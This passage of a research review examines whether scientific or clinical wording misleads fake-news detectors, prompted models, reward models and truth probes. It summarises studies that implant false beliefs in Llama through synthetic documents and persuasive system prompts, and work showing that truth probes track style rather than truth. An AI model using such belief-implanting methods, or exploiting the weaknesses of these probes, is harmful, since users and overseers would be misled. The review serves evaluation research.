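L_news penalises wrong verdicts on the original article. L_style penalises differences between the verdict on the original and the verdicts on its two rewrites, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. GPT-3.5 first labels each fake article for four problems, such as misleading information or a lack of credible sources, and L_attr penalises the detector for predicting these labels wrongly. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for RoBERTa trained with SheepDog and with ordinary training.

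| Dataset | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

SheepDog did better on the restyled articles and no worse on the originals. On LUN, it gained 11 points on the originals. LUN's test articles come from websites that are absent from the training data, so a detector that has learned the house styles of particular sites is at a disadvantage even when the articles haven't been restyled.

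Nearly all the benefit came from the rewrites. Without them, SheepDog scored 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as RoBERTa. It still scored 84.8 without the notes on problems.

However, the result depended on which styles the training rewrites covered. SheepDog scored about 86 on the restyled LUN articles when all the unreliable rewrites were "sensational", but about 77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". The *National Enquirer* is presumably closer to "sensational". GPT-3.5 wrote the training rewrites and the test articles, which may have made the test easier. Training data for a detector meant to ignore academic style should therefore include academic rewrites, because training on newspaper styles may not carry over.

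### When polished prose counts against a text

A detector can also learn to treat fluent, professional prose as a sign of fake news. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten detectors on real news by people, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT. All the machine-written text in the training data was fake, so a detector could label all of that text correctly just by recognizing that a machine wrote it.

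The detectors recognised at least 98% of ChatGPT's fake articles, but usually far fewer of the fake articles that people had written. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real news, the detectors recognised only 24–60% of the paraphrased articles as real, depending on the detector and the dataset. On GossipCop, a detector based on RoBERTa correctly classified 81% of the human-written real articles but only 24% of the paraphrased ones. Human raters had found the paraphrases about as readable and authentic as the originals, so poor writing probably doesn't explain the errors.

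Adding paraphrased real news to the training data raised the detectors' accuracy on such articles to 88–97%. Nearly all of the detectors also got better at recognising human-written fake news, by up to 32 points. But Su and colleagues' before-and-after comparison leaves out human-written real news, so some of the improvement on fake news could come from the detectors becoming more inclined to call any human-written article fake.

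In Su's experiment, a professional rewrite made the detectors less likely to classify true articles as true. Whether a detector favors or penalizes a style depends on its training data, so one trained on machine-written medical misinformation could well classify academic prose as false.

### Reversing the link between style and truth

Wan and colleagues tested seven detectors on 16 datasets in *Truth over Tricks*, the most systematic study of such cues. Fourteen of these datasets were existing collections of rumours, fake news and other misinformation. The researchers made the other two, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, by turning the answers to factual questions into statements and falsifying some of them.

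The researchers began with four cues already in the datasets: sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a language model finds the wording. For each cue, they trained a separate classifier to label the texts. They chose training and test texts so that the link between the cue and truth in the training set was reversed in the test set. For comparison, they trained each detector on a random sample of the same size.

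Averaging the published accuracies of the detector based on DeBERTa gives these results:

| Cue | Random training sample | Reversed cue | Datasets where accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81% | 57% | 13 of 15 |
| Style | 82% | 73% | 8 of 16 |
| Topic | 82% | 73% | 12 of 16 |
| Perplexity | 81% | 54% | 14 of 16 |

(The sentiment row leaves out one dataset that has no usable comparison.)

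On average, subjective or neutral style had a smaller effect than sentiment or perplexity, and accuracy rose on three datasets when the researchers reversed the style. But accuracy fell sharply on the datasets of factual statements, from 98% to 14% on Streaming-Misinfo and from 47% to 0% on NQ-Misinfo. Results for single datasets may be unreliable because some test sets seem to be tiny. For example, accuracies of 92.9% and 85.7% match 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14.

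The researchers also inserted cues by having Llama 3 rewrite the texts. They prompted it for a general rewrite, such as a paraphrase, or for positive or negative sentiment, a formal or informal tone, simple or complex words, or the style of a young or old person or of a man or woman. The cue again appeared with one label in training and mostly with the other in testing. The table gives average accuracies over the 16 datasets, in percent. CATCH is one of three detectors in the study that use methods for reducing bias, and the last two columns are for language models that the researchers prompted but did not train.

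| Inserted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | CATCH | Mistral (prompted) | Llama 3 (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 14.9 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Author's age | 73.4 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
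| Author's gender | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Tone and word choice are the features in these tests closest to academic register, and the trained detectors' verdicts followed them almost completely. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false texts, an accuracy of 6.7% would mean the detector accepted at least 87% of the false texts as true. Detectors that used bias-reducing methods did little better.

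On a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the DeBERTa detector's accuracy on the reversed test fell as training went on. After training with inserted sentiment, the same kind of detector became up to 27% better at classifying the sentiment of unrelated texts, although its training labels were only "real" and "fake". Detectors also became more confident as their accuracy fell, so a high probability from such a detector is not a reliable sign that its label is correct.

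These are worst-case figures. When Wan and colleagues used the rewritten texts without linking the cue to the label, accuracy changed only slightly, so the large losses came from training data in which formal wording predicted the label. A detector trained on more varied data would probably do much better, since counterexamples would teach it to rely on whether a text is true rather than how it is worded.

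Two results in the table are less reassuring than they look. The prompted language models barely reacted to the cues, but they were never given the misleading training data, so they could not learn from it. They were also only slightly more accurate than chance to begin with. The detectors resisted the cues about age and gender, probably because the texts barely contained them. Human experts who tried to identify the intended author agreed with the instructions little more than chance.

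Wan and colleagues' remedy has a language model rewrite every text before the detector sees it, both in training and in use. They tried paraphrasing, summarising, and rewriting the text to make the cue neutral, for example with a neutral tone. With the DeBERTa detector, accuracy changed as follows:

| Inserted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
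| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |

The largest improvement the paper reports, 838%, is one detector's rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. The DeBERTa detector scored about 80% on the original data, so even the best rewrite recovered only about two thirds of the loss from tone or word choice. Combining rewrites helped. On vaccine tweets with inserted tone, summarising and then neutralising the text gave 79%, compared with 71% for summarising alone.

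When there was no effective cue to remove, as with the author's age, the remedy lowered DeBERTa's score by 2 to 5 points, perhaps because some rewrites changed the content. It also requires a call to a language model for every text the detector classifies, and a summary that drops a "may" or a "not" could turn a true claim into a false one. Paraphrasing looks like the best of the three for academic wording, because it worked best against both tone and word choice for this detector.

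### Scientific text and newer detectors

Except for the tests of tone and word choice in *Truth over Tricks*, these experiments concern journalistic style or machine authorship. One of Wu and colleagues' examples, an LUN article claiming that cannabis oil cures cancer, is closer to the medical claims that matter here. The RoBERTa detector correctly rejected the original but accepted two restyled versions, while SheepDog rejected all three. But this is a single example, and the restyling imitated news outlets, not medical journals.

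Braud and Søgaard's results on scientific fraud come only from academic papers, so they can't show whether a detector would trust a false claim more in academic wording than in plain wording. Fraud labels also don't establish whether a paper's conclusion is true, since honest papers can be wrong and a paper with invented data may still reach a true conclusion.

Training data for detecting false claims in scientific text could easily have the same flaw as Su and colleagues' original training data. For example, MedHallu takes its true answers from biomedical papers and its false ones from a language model, so a detector trained on it might learn to tell researchers' writing from a language model's, and then accept a false conclusion that a researcher wrote. An obvious precaution would be to add true answers written by the language model, as Su and colleagues did with news.

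The trained detectors in these experiments are mostly built on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which are small by current standards, so the experiments can't show whether detectors trained in 2026 do better. Lai's 2026 study used much newer models, but prompted them without training them as detectors. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected real entertainment news more often than real hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories as hard news made only small, inconsistent differences. These models may rely less on style than the small detectors do, but they also weren't trained on labelled news in which style predicted the answer. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning a current model on the same skewed data and testing it with the style cue reversed.

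## What the tests show for language models asked to judge claims

The trained detectors learned to judge by style from badly assembled sets of labels. A language model that is asked whether a claim is true has not been trained on such labels, but pretraining may have taught it to associate scholarly or clinical wording with truth, as the persona hypothesis suggests. In a widely reported medical study, models accepted false advice in hospital notes about five times as often as health myths from Reddit. This fits the hypothesis, but the notes and the posts contained different claims, so style may not explain the difference. More controlled experiments give less consistent results.

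### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, gave language models false medical claims from three collections. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary by the site HealthManagement, two physicians created one collection by adding a single false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. For another, physicians picked 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 forum posts. The third consists of short clinical scenarios prepared by physicians. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, says there were 300 scenarios and that the forum posts were common health myths from Reddit.

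When a neutral prompt asked the models to identify any incorrect or invented medical information, they accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) gives separate rates for the notes and the Reddit posts. HealthManagement reports only that the rate for the scenarios was low.

| Collection | False claims | Accepted with a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real discharge notes | One invented recommendation per note | 46.1% |
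| Clinical scenarios by physicians | Invented for the study | Low |
| Reddit posts | Myths already in circulation | 8.9% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of discharge notes, Reddit posts and scenarios. If the models accepted the scenarios about as rarely as the Reddit posts, discharge notes must account for roughly 60% of the average.

Published accounts differ on the size of the study. The press release mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives 20 models and more than a million prompts. HealthManagement, Dennstädt and a commentary credited to *The Lancet*, which appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, all give 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The larger numbers are almost certainly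 right for the published study, since the commentary introduces the paper to the journal's own readers. The smaller ones may describe an earlier stage of the work.

The models differed so much that the averages say little about any one of them. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, accepted over 60%. According to HealthManagement, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Size wasn't everything, because gpt-oss-20B, a medium-sized model, had the lowest acceptance rate of the models that gave usable answers, as Henry Miller reports in Science-Based Medicine. (Some accounts call GPT-4o the least susceptible. It seems to have come first on a score that also rewards spotting bad arguments.)

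Models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. Medical models are often small, and size could account for much of the difference, so this result alone doesn't show that training on clinical text teaches a model to trust clinical text. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted 0% of the false claims because it refused almost every prompt. Future tests should count refusals separately, because otherwise a model that rarely answers may rank best.

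### Did the wording make the difference?

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, drew a strong conclusion about such models in the press release: "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written." Others have adopted this reading, including the viewpoint article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026), which describes the study as documenting "clinical language shielding", where medical terminology protects a false claim from scrutiny.

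This conclusion would follow if the models had read the same claims in both styles. Some of the coverage implies that they did. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* describes the "exact same claim" in casual and clinical wording, Miller also writes of the same false claims, and Dennstädt hedges with "same or similar". But the press release and HealthManagement both describe three separate bodies of content, and the examples bear this out. The false advice in the discharge notes included drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, avoiding citrus before laboratory tests, and dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The Reddit myths included inserting garlic into the rectum to support the immune system, and the idea that certain foods work as well as prescription blood thinners. (Live Science places the garlic advice in a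 discharge note, whereas HealthManagement lists it among the social-media claims, which fits its origin better.)

Advice to avoid citrus before a blood test sounds like something a hospital might say, and garlic in the rectum does not. A difference in plausibility could produce the whole gap even if style had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models accept 50% of plausible false claims and 5% of absurd ones, however anyone words them. If 90% of the claims in the notes are plausible and only 10% of those on Reddit are, the acceptance rates will be

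notes: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%

Reddit: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%

These are close to the real figures of 46.1% and 8.9%. Nobody knows whether the claims differed this much, but the calculation shows that the gap is weak evidence about the effect of wording unless the claims are matched.

The collections also differ in other ways. The Reddit myths were already circulating, so the models' training data may have included articles debunking them, whereas physicians had only just invented the advice in the notes. A discharge note concerns a particular patient, whose doctor might have an unusual reason for a recommendation. The rest of each note was genuine, which gives a reader some reason to trust the inserted sentence too. A model that treats hospitals as reliable sources would also accept more of a note's contents, whatever its style.

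The clinical scenarios are evidence against the view that clinical wording alone makes models accept false claims. Physicians wrote both the scenarios and the notes, yet the models seldom accepted the false claims in the scenarios. The difference may be because the scenarios used plainer language than the notes, or because their errors were easier to spot.

The study also can't show whether the models were worse at judging notes or just more lenient towards them, because it measured acceptance only for false claims. In the bell-curve model used earlier for matched pairs, a classifier that accepts 46.1% of false claims and 95% of true ones has the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.74) as one that accepts 8.9% of false claims and 65% of true ones. So the models could have been equally good at telling true from false in both collections, with a much lower threshold for accepting claims in hospital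 notes. Some leniency would be reasonable, because real discharge notes presumably contain bad advice less often than Reddit threads do, but it would still be dangerous in a system meant to find errors in discharge notes.

The 46% is still a practical problem for a hospital that wants a model to check its records. The study is good evidence that many models miss false advice in discharge notes, but weak evidence that they would have caught the same advice in plain words. Swapping claims between the collections, for example by putting the cold milk claim in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note, would have tested this directly.

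### Appeals to authority, and to everyone else

One part of the study did hold the claims constant. The researchers presented each item again with ten other prompts, each built around a logical fallacy. For the appeal to authority, they wrote that a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation, then asked whether it was medically correct.

This raised acceptance only from 32% to 35%, according to Miller. A "slippery slope" prompt, which warned of serious consequences if the patient ignored the advice, raised it to 34%. An appeal to popularity, which claimed that many people supported the statement, cut acceptance to about one in eight. Most of the other fallacies also lowered acceptance or made no significant difference.

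HealthManagement reports that appeals to authority increased acceptance for the discharge notes and clinical scenarios but made no material difference for the Reddit posts. Live Science reports that the senior clinician's endorsement made models more sceptical, but it groups this prompt with "everyone knows this works", which is an appeal to popularity. Four other accounts agree that authority raised acceptance, so Live Science is probably wrong on this point.

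A rise of three points is small compared with the 37-point gap between the notes and the Reddit posts. If the models had accepted the notes mainly because a doctor appeared to have written them, a doctor's endorsement might be expected to have a larger effect on the Reddit claims. The comparison isn't decisive, because telling a model that a senior clinician agrees may sound like an attempt to win an argument, while a discharge note simply looks like a hospital document.

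The appeal to popularity is better evidence that wording can change a verdict, because it lowered acceptance by almost 20 points without changing the claim. The drop counts as an improvement only because every claim in the study was false. A model that rejects claims because they come with the phrase "many people support this" may reject true ones just as often. Miller also reports that models wrongly detected a fallacy in up to 62% of the neutral prompts, which contained none.

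### The same text under a different name

Naming a source can change how a model judges the same text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once without a source and once under each of nine labels, such as "a person", "a person from France" or the name of a language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

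Without a label, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it in all four models. The largest fall, 6.2 points, was in Deepseek Reasoner, which a Chinese company developed. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. In one case, its agreement with a statement favouring Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

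Germani and Spitale's experiment measured agreement, which is not a judgment of truth, and many of the topics are matters of opinion. It shows that naming a source can change a model's agreement even when the style stays the same, and that the size of this effect depends on the topic. On the war in Gaza, for example, the Chinese label slightly *raised* Deepseek Reasoner's agreement. A discharge note implies a source, so a source effect could explain part of the gap in the medical study. The average effect of a few points is too small to explain the whole gap, but a hospital may have a larger effect than a nationality. The experiment did not test labels such as "a doctor" or "a scientist".

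Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked models to classify news outlets as reliable or unreliable without any further information, and to justify each verdict with keywords. Lai summarises their work as a sign that models may rely on word associations instead of reasoning about the context, and may confuse the form of language with reliability. That is plausible, but a model's rating of an outlet draws on whatever it has read about that outlet, so the rating is weak evidence of how the model would treat an unsigned paragraph in the outlet's style. The keywords are weak evidence too, because a model can produce a sensible justification that had no influence on its verdict.

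### Real celebrity news that models call fake

Lai ran the check missing from the medical study, though on news, using the 50 celebrity stories rewritten as hard news. Entertainment stories are written in a livelier style than hard news, but they also cover different events, whereas the rewrites change only the style, at least in principle. All the articles were real, so every verdict of "fake" was an error.

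| Model | Errors on entertainment | Errors on hard news | Errors on 50 originals | Errors on 50 rewrites | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the rewrites in sober prose, DeepSeek-V3.2 made as many errors as before and GPT-5.2 made more. If a lively style had caused the errors, the rewrites should have removed many of them. For GPT-5.2, seven answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. That increase in errors isn't significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.18), so it doesn't show that sober prose makes GPT-5.2 more likely to judge claims false.

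With fifty articles, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in GPT-5.2's error rate runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 21. Style is therefore unlikely to explain its 8.8-point gap between entertainment and hard news, provided the rewrites changed the style and nothing else that matters. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 10, so style could still explain a good part of its 10.1-point gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 also gave such inconsistent answers when Lai resubmitted identical text that its six flips may be noise.

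The models' one-sentence reasons for their verdicts suggest other causes. Lai sorted 85 wrong verdicts by stated reason and found 35 based on the idea that claims about private life are impossible to verify and 27 based on distrust of entertainment journalism as such. Six of these fitted both categories, and the remaining 29 verdicts fitted neither. Only one person did the coding, and a stated reason may not be the real one, but the pattern would explain the results of the rewrites, since putting a divorce rumour into neutral prose doesn't make it easier to verify.

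Changing the instructions had more effect than changing the style, though only for one model. Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and asked it to assess the article's specific claims. This prompt corrected 77 of the 155 errors the model had repeated under the neutral prompt. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, the same prompt corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones.

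In a side experiment in Lai's paper, DeepSeek-V3.2 identified only 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment stories as fake, so it accepted nearly half of them. The expert prompt raised this to 53.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The main experiments used only real stories, so they couldn't measure false acceptance, and the near-perfect results of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are hard to interpret. These models may be good at judging celebrity news, may have been trained on reports of how the stories turned out, or may label almost everything real.

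Lai's result makes it less likely that current models judge news mainly by its tone. But hard news differs from academic prose, so a model whose judgments aren't affected by a breezy style in a celebrity story could still be more likely to accept a claim because it uses technical terms such as "metacarpophalangeal".

### References and technical language in evidence

Wan, Wallace and Klein tested scientific features by showing models pairs of web passages that gave opposite answers to a contested question. They calculated each passage's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model's yes-or-no answer matched the passage's. They presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favour a passage according to its position. For LLaMA-2 Chat, the dataset contained 2,208 passages on 238 questions.

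The researchers then had another language model edit the passages that argued for "yes". Some edits added references to scientific sources, used technical language, or made the text sound more objective or more confident. One added the name and phone number of an invented author. Others made the passage more relevant to the question, for example by adding a sentence that stated the answer. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the passage. Compared with the control, only the relevance edits raised the win rate substantially.

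The unedited passages fit this pattern. Neither a standard readability score nor the number of different words in a passage was related to its win rate in any of the five models. A passage's similarity to the question was strongly related to its win rate in every model except GPT-4, for which the researchers had only 38 usable passages.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that scientific style automatically persuades language models, but the edits may have hidden an effect of style. In one of the paper's examples, the original text argues that landline phones are secure and urges readers to use them to verify strange requests. The "objective" version drops the advice, opens with the decline of landlines, and says only that they "may offer more secure communication". A model that judges the second version a less convincing argument for landlines is correct. If the objective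 style made the text more convincing and the weaker argument made it less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The task also discouraged the models from judging credibility. The prompt limited them to the information in the two passages, so a model that complied would favor whichever passage answered the question most directly. The relevance edits made passages do roughly that.

In another test, the researchers asked the models to rate each passage's credibility from one to five. These ratings had little relation to which passages the models followed. So references may well have no effect on which passage a model follows but still raise the rating it gives, or the reverse. Results from one way of asking shouldn't be applied to another without a test.

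However, research on language models as judges, which grade or compare other models' answers, has found that they prefer answers that look authoritative. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of this research, lists this preference among the biases that all such judges share, along with preferences for long and well-formatted answers. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a way to measure the preference for authoritative-looking answers by adding a book citation, a website, or a quotation from a famous person to an answer.

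The two lines of research may not contradict each other. A judge that compares answers for quality has some reason to prefer one with sources, because citing sources is part of giving a good answer. In Wan's task, the passage was only a means of answering a question, and a reference in it didn't help with that. A judge that can't look up the references is dangerous because it gives an invented book as much credit as a real one. People who use a model to grade answers for truth should either give it access to the sources or remove the references first.

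### Reward models that favour jargon

Jargon is one ingredient of academic style that researchers have varied with some care. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how it affects preference models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Some of these are reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people would choose the first answer:

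P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(score 1 − score 2)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. They then used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make two versions of each answer, one with added jargon and one without. In the plain version of one answer, about the benefits of exercise, exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice as the human preference.

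Two measures summarise the results. The skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the jargon version higher. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. If the model prefers the jargon version in 70 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in only 30, the skew is 70%, and the miscalibration rate is at least 40% and could be as high as 100%, depending on whether they favour the jargon in the same pairs. (These numbers are invented.)

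For jargon, the four reward models had an average miscalibration rate above 50%, meaning that they disagreed with people about as often as a coin toss would, or slightly more. They preferred jargon much more often than people did. The rate was similarly high for vague answers but only about 15% for answers formatted as lists, because people liked the lists too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models' preference for jargon may come from their training data. All four reward models learned from the same collection of human choices, and the researchers examined 2,500 of those choices. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people chose it only 54.4% of the time, so if the models' preference comes from this imbalance, training must have amplified it. Across all five features in the study, including length and flattery, the amount of a feature in the rewritten pairs correlated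 slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with the models' (+0.36).

The 54.4% doesn't prove that the original raters liked jargon. They may have chosen answers with technical terms because those answers were more accurate or more complete. If so, the models learned to favor the terms themselves, which would be the same kind of shortcut as in the two-by-two grid of style and truth, with "preferred" as the label instead of "true". The two groups of raters may also simply have had different tastes.

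The researchers also asked three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answer was better. Their choices differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness, not jargon. That fits the contrast in *Truth over Tricks* between prompted models and trained detectors, since only the detectors had a chance to learn a misleading cue from labelled examples. But the prompted models were also much larger than most of the reward models, so size could explain some of the difference.

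A model that prefers the technical version of an answer hasn't necessarily made a factual error, because the two versions were meant to have the same content. (The exercise example isn't a perfect match, since the breakdown of fat cells' stored fat is a more specific claim than a healthy body weight.) The skew also records only which version scored higher, not by how much. If jargon adds a tenth of a point and a factual error subtracts two points, a reward model could prefer jargon in every pair and still never rank a false technical answer above a true plain one. If jargon adds three points, the model would regularly rank the false answer higher.

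The same method could settle this if researchers added false answers to the true ones, wrote a plain and a technical version of each, and asked the model whether the answer is true instead of whether it is good. Bharadwaj, Omar, Lai, Wan and their colleagues did not run that comparison, and the newest models they tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all have successors. A developer who plans to rely on a current model's verdicts would have to run the comparison on that model.

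## What the tests show for probes of a model's internal activations

When a prompted model judges whether a claim is true, its answer depends partly on how the question is phrased and how developers trained the model to answer. A probe instead uses the model's activations, which may contain information about truth that doesn't reach the answer. But wording affects activations too, and probes have failed several tests that changed the wording. Those tests used typos, translations and paraphrases, not academic style, so they are only indirect evidence about whether scientific-sounding text misleads probes.

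### How a truth probe works

To build a probe, researchers run statements labelled true or false through a language model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Each statement becomes a list of numbers **h**, with 8,192 entries in a large model such as Llama-3.3-70B. They then fit a linear classifier, typically a logistic regression:

P(true) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and σ again maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers often call **w** a "truth direction" because moving the activations along it raises the probability of "true".

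The name "truth direction" is too strong for what the method finds. If the true statements in the training data are mostly academic, **w** may mainly represent style, as the experiment with 37 text features suggests.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe, which can have thousands of weights, could separate true statements from false ones even without a trained model. When the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were replaced with random numbers, four kinds of probe scored AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the information the probes use comes from pretraining. But a pretrained model also represents style and topic, and this control can't show whether the probes detect those or truth.

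In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a three-layer network on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark then argued that a single direction in activation space was enough to separate them, and that this direction stayed consistent across tasks. Later researchers found that probes often failed on new datasets and on negated statements.

### Probes that find something other than truth

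Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each question with both "yes" and "no" and records the activations for each version. It then looks for a probe whose two probabilities are consistent (they add up to one) and confident (one of them is close to zero). For each question, the probe minimises

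[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises low confidence. The idea is that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every academic question, and the reverse for every plain one. The two terms of the loss are then [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and min{1, 0}² = 0 for an academic question, and both are also zero for a plain one. This probe gets a perfect score without any information about the answers. The proof shows only that such probes exist, since a linear probe may not be able to express them and training may not find them.

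The experiments showed that training often finds features unrelated to the intended task. In one, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, as did two other unsupervised methods.

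Both versions of a prompt ended in the same word, but comparing them didn't cancel out its effect, presumably because the word also changed how the model represented the answer. The style of a question is also the same in both versions, so comparing them may not remove its influence either.

In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, chosen at random for each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But when reviews were grouped by Alice's opinion, a plot of the activations still showed positive and negative reviews separately within each group. The model still represented the review's sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's opinion.

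Training with labels protects a probe from cues such as "Banana", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but not from cues that correlate with the label, as academic style might. In the audit of TruthfulQA, for instance, probes trained with correct labels did worse than chance when negation and length pointed to the wrong answers.

A labelled probe can also be wrong because the model has learned a falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 machine-written documents that supported it, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. A probe trained on 200 true and false answers to general questions then usually classified the implanted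 claim as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were mostly blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

This kind of error comes from wrong information in the model, which the probe read correctly, and is unrelated to the wording of the claim being judged.

To test prompting, the researchers had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) to make each false claim as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. The probe then usually classified the claim as true. But when the researchers told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, it repeated the claim much less often. So persuasive text can change how a probe classifies a claim without lastingly changing the model's answers. These prompts added arguments as well as style, so the result doesn't show that style alone would change the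 probe's classification.

The researchers also trained a second kind of probe to detect implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the probe on each of these claims and on 20 facts they had not implanted, each time training it on the other 59 subjects. The probe caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

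When the researchers broke one of these probes down into simpler features, they found some that had little to do with truth, including features that responded to "normalness", meaning text that was statistically typical or culturally conservative. The machine-written documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the researchers suspect that the probe used this difference to spot implanted claims. If so, a probe meant to detect falsehoods was partly detecting the style of the documents used to implant them.

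### What happens when the statements are reworded

Haller and colleagues tested whether truth can still be read from a model's activations as statements become less like its pretraining text. They used ten models from four families (OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma) and four datasets: short true-or-false statements, TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. They compared their linear probe, their three-layer network and P(True), the method of asking the model directly whether a statement is true.

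To measure how unusual a statement was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | preceding tokens))

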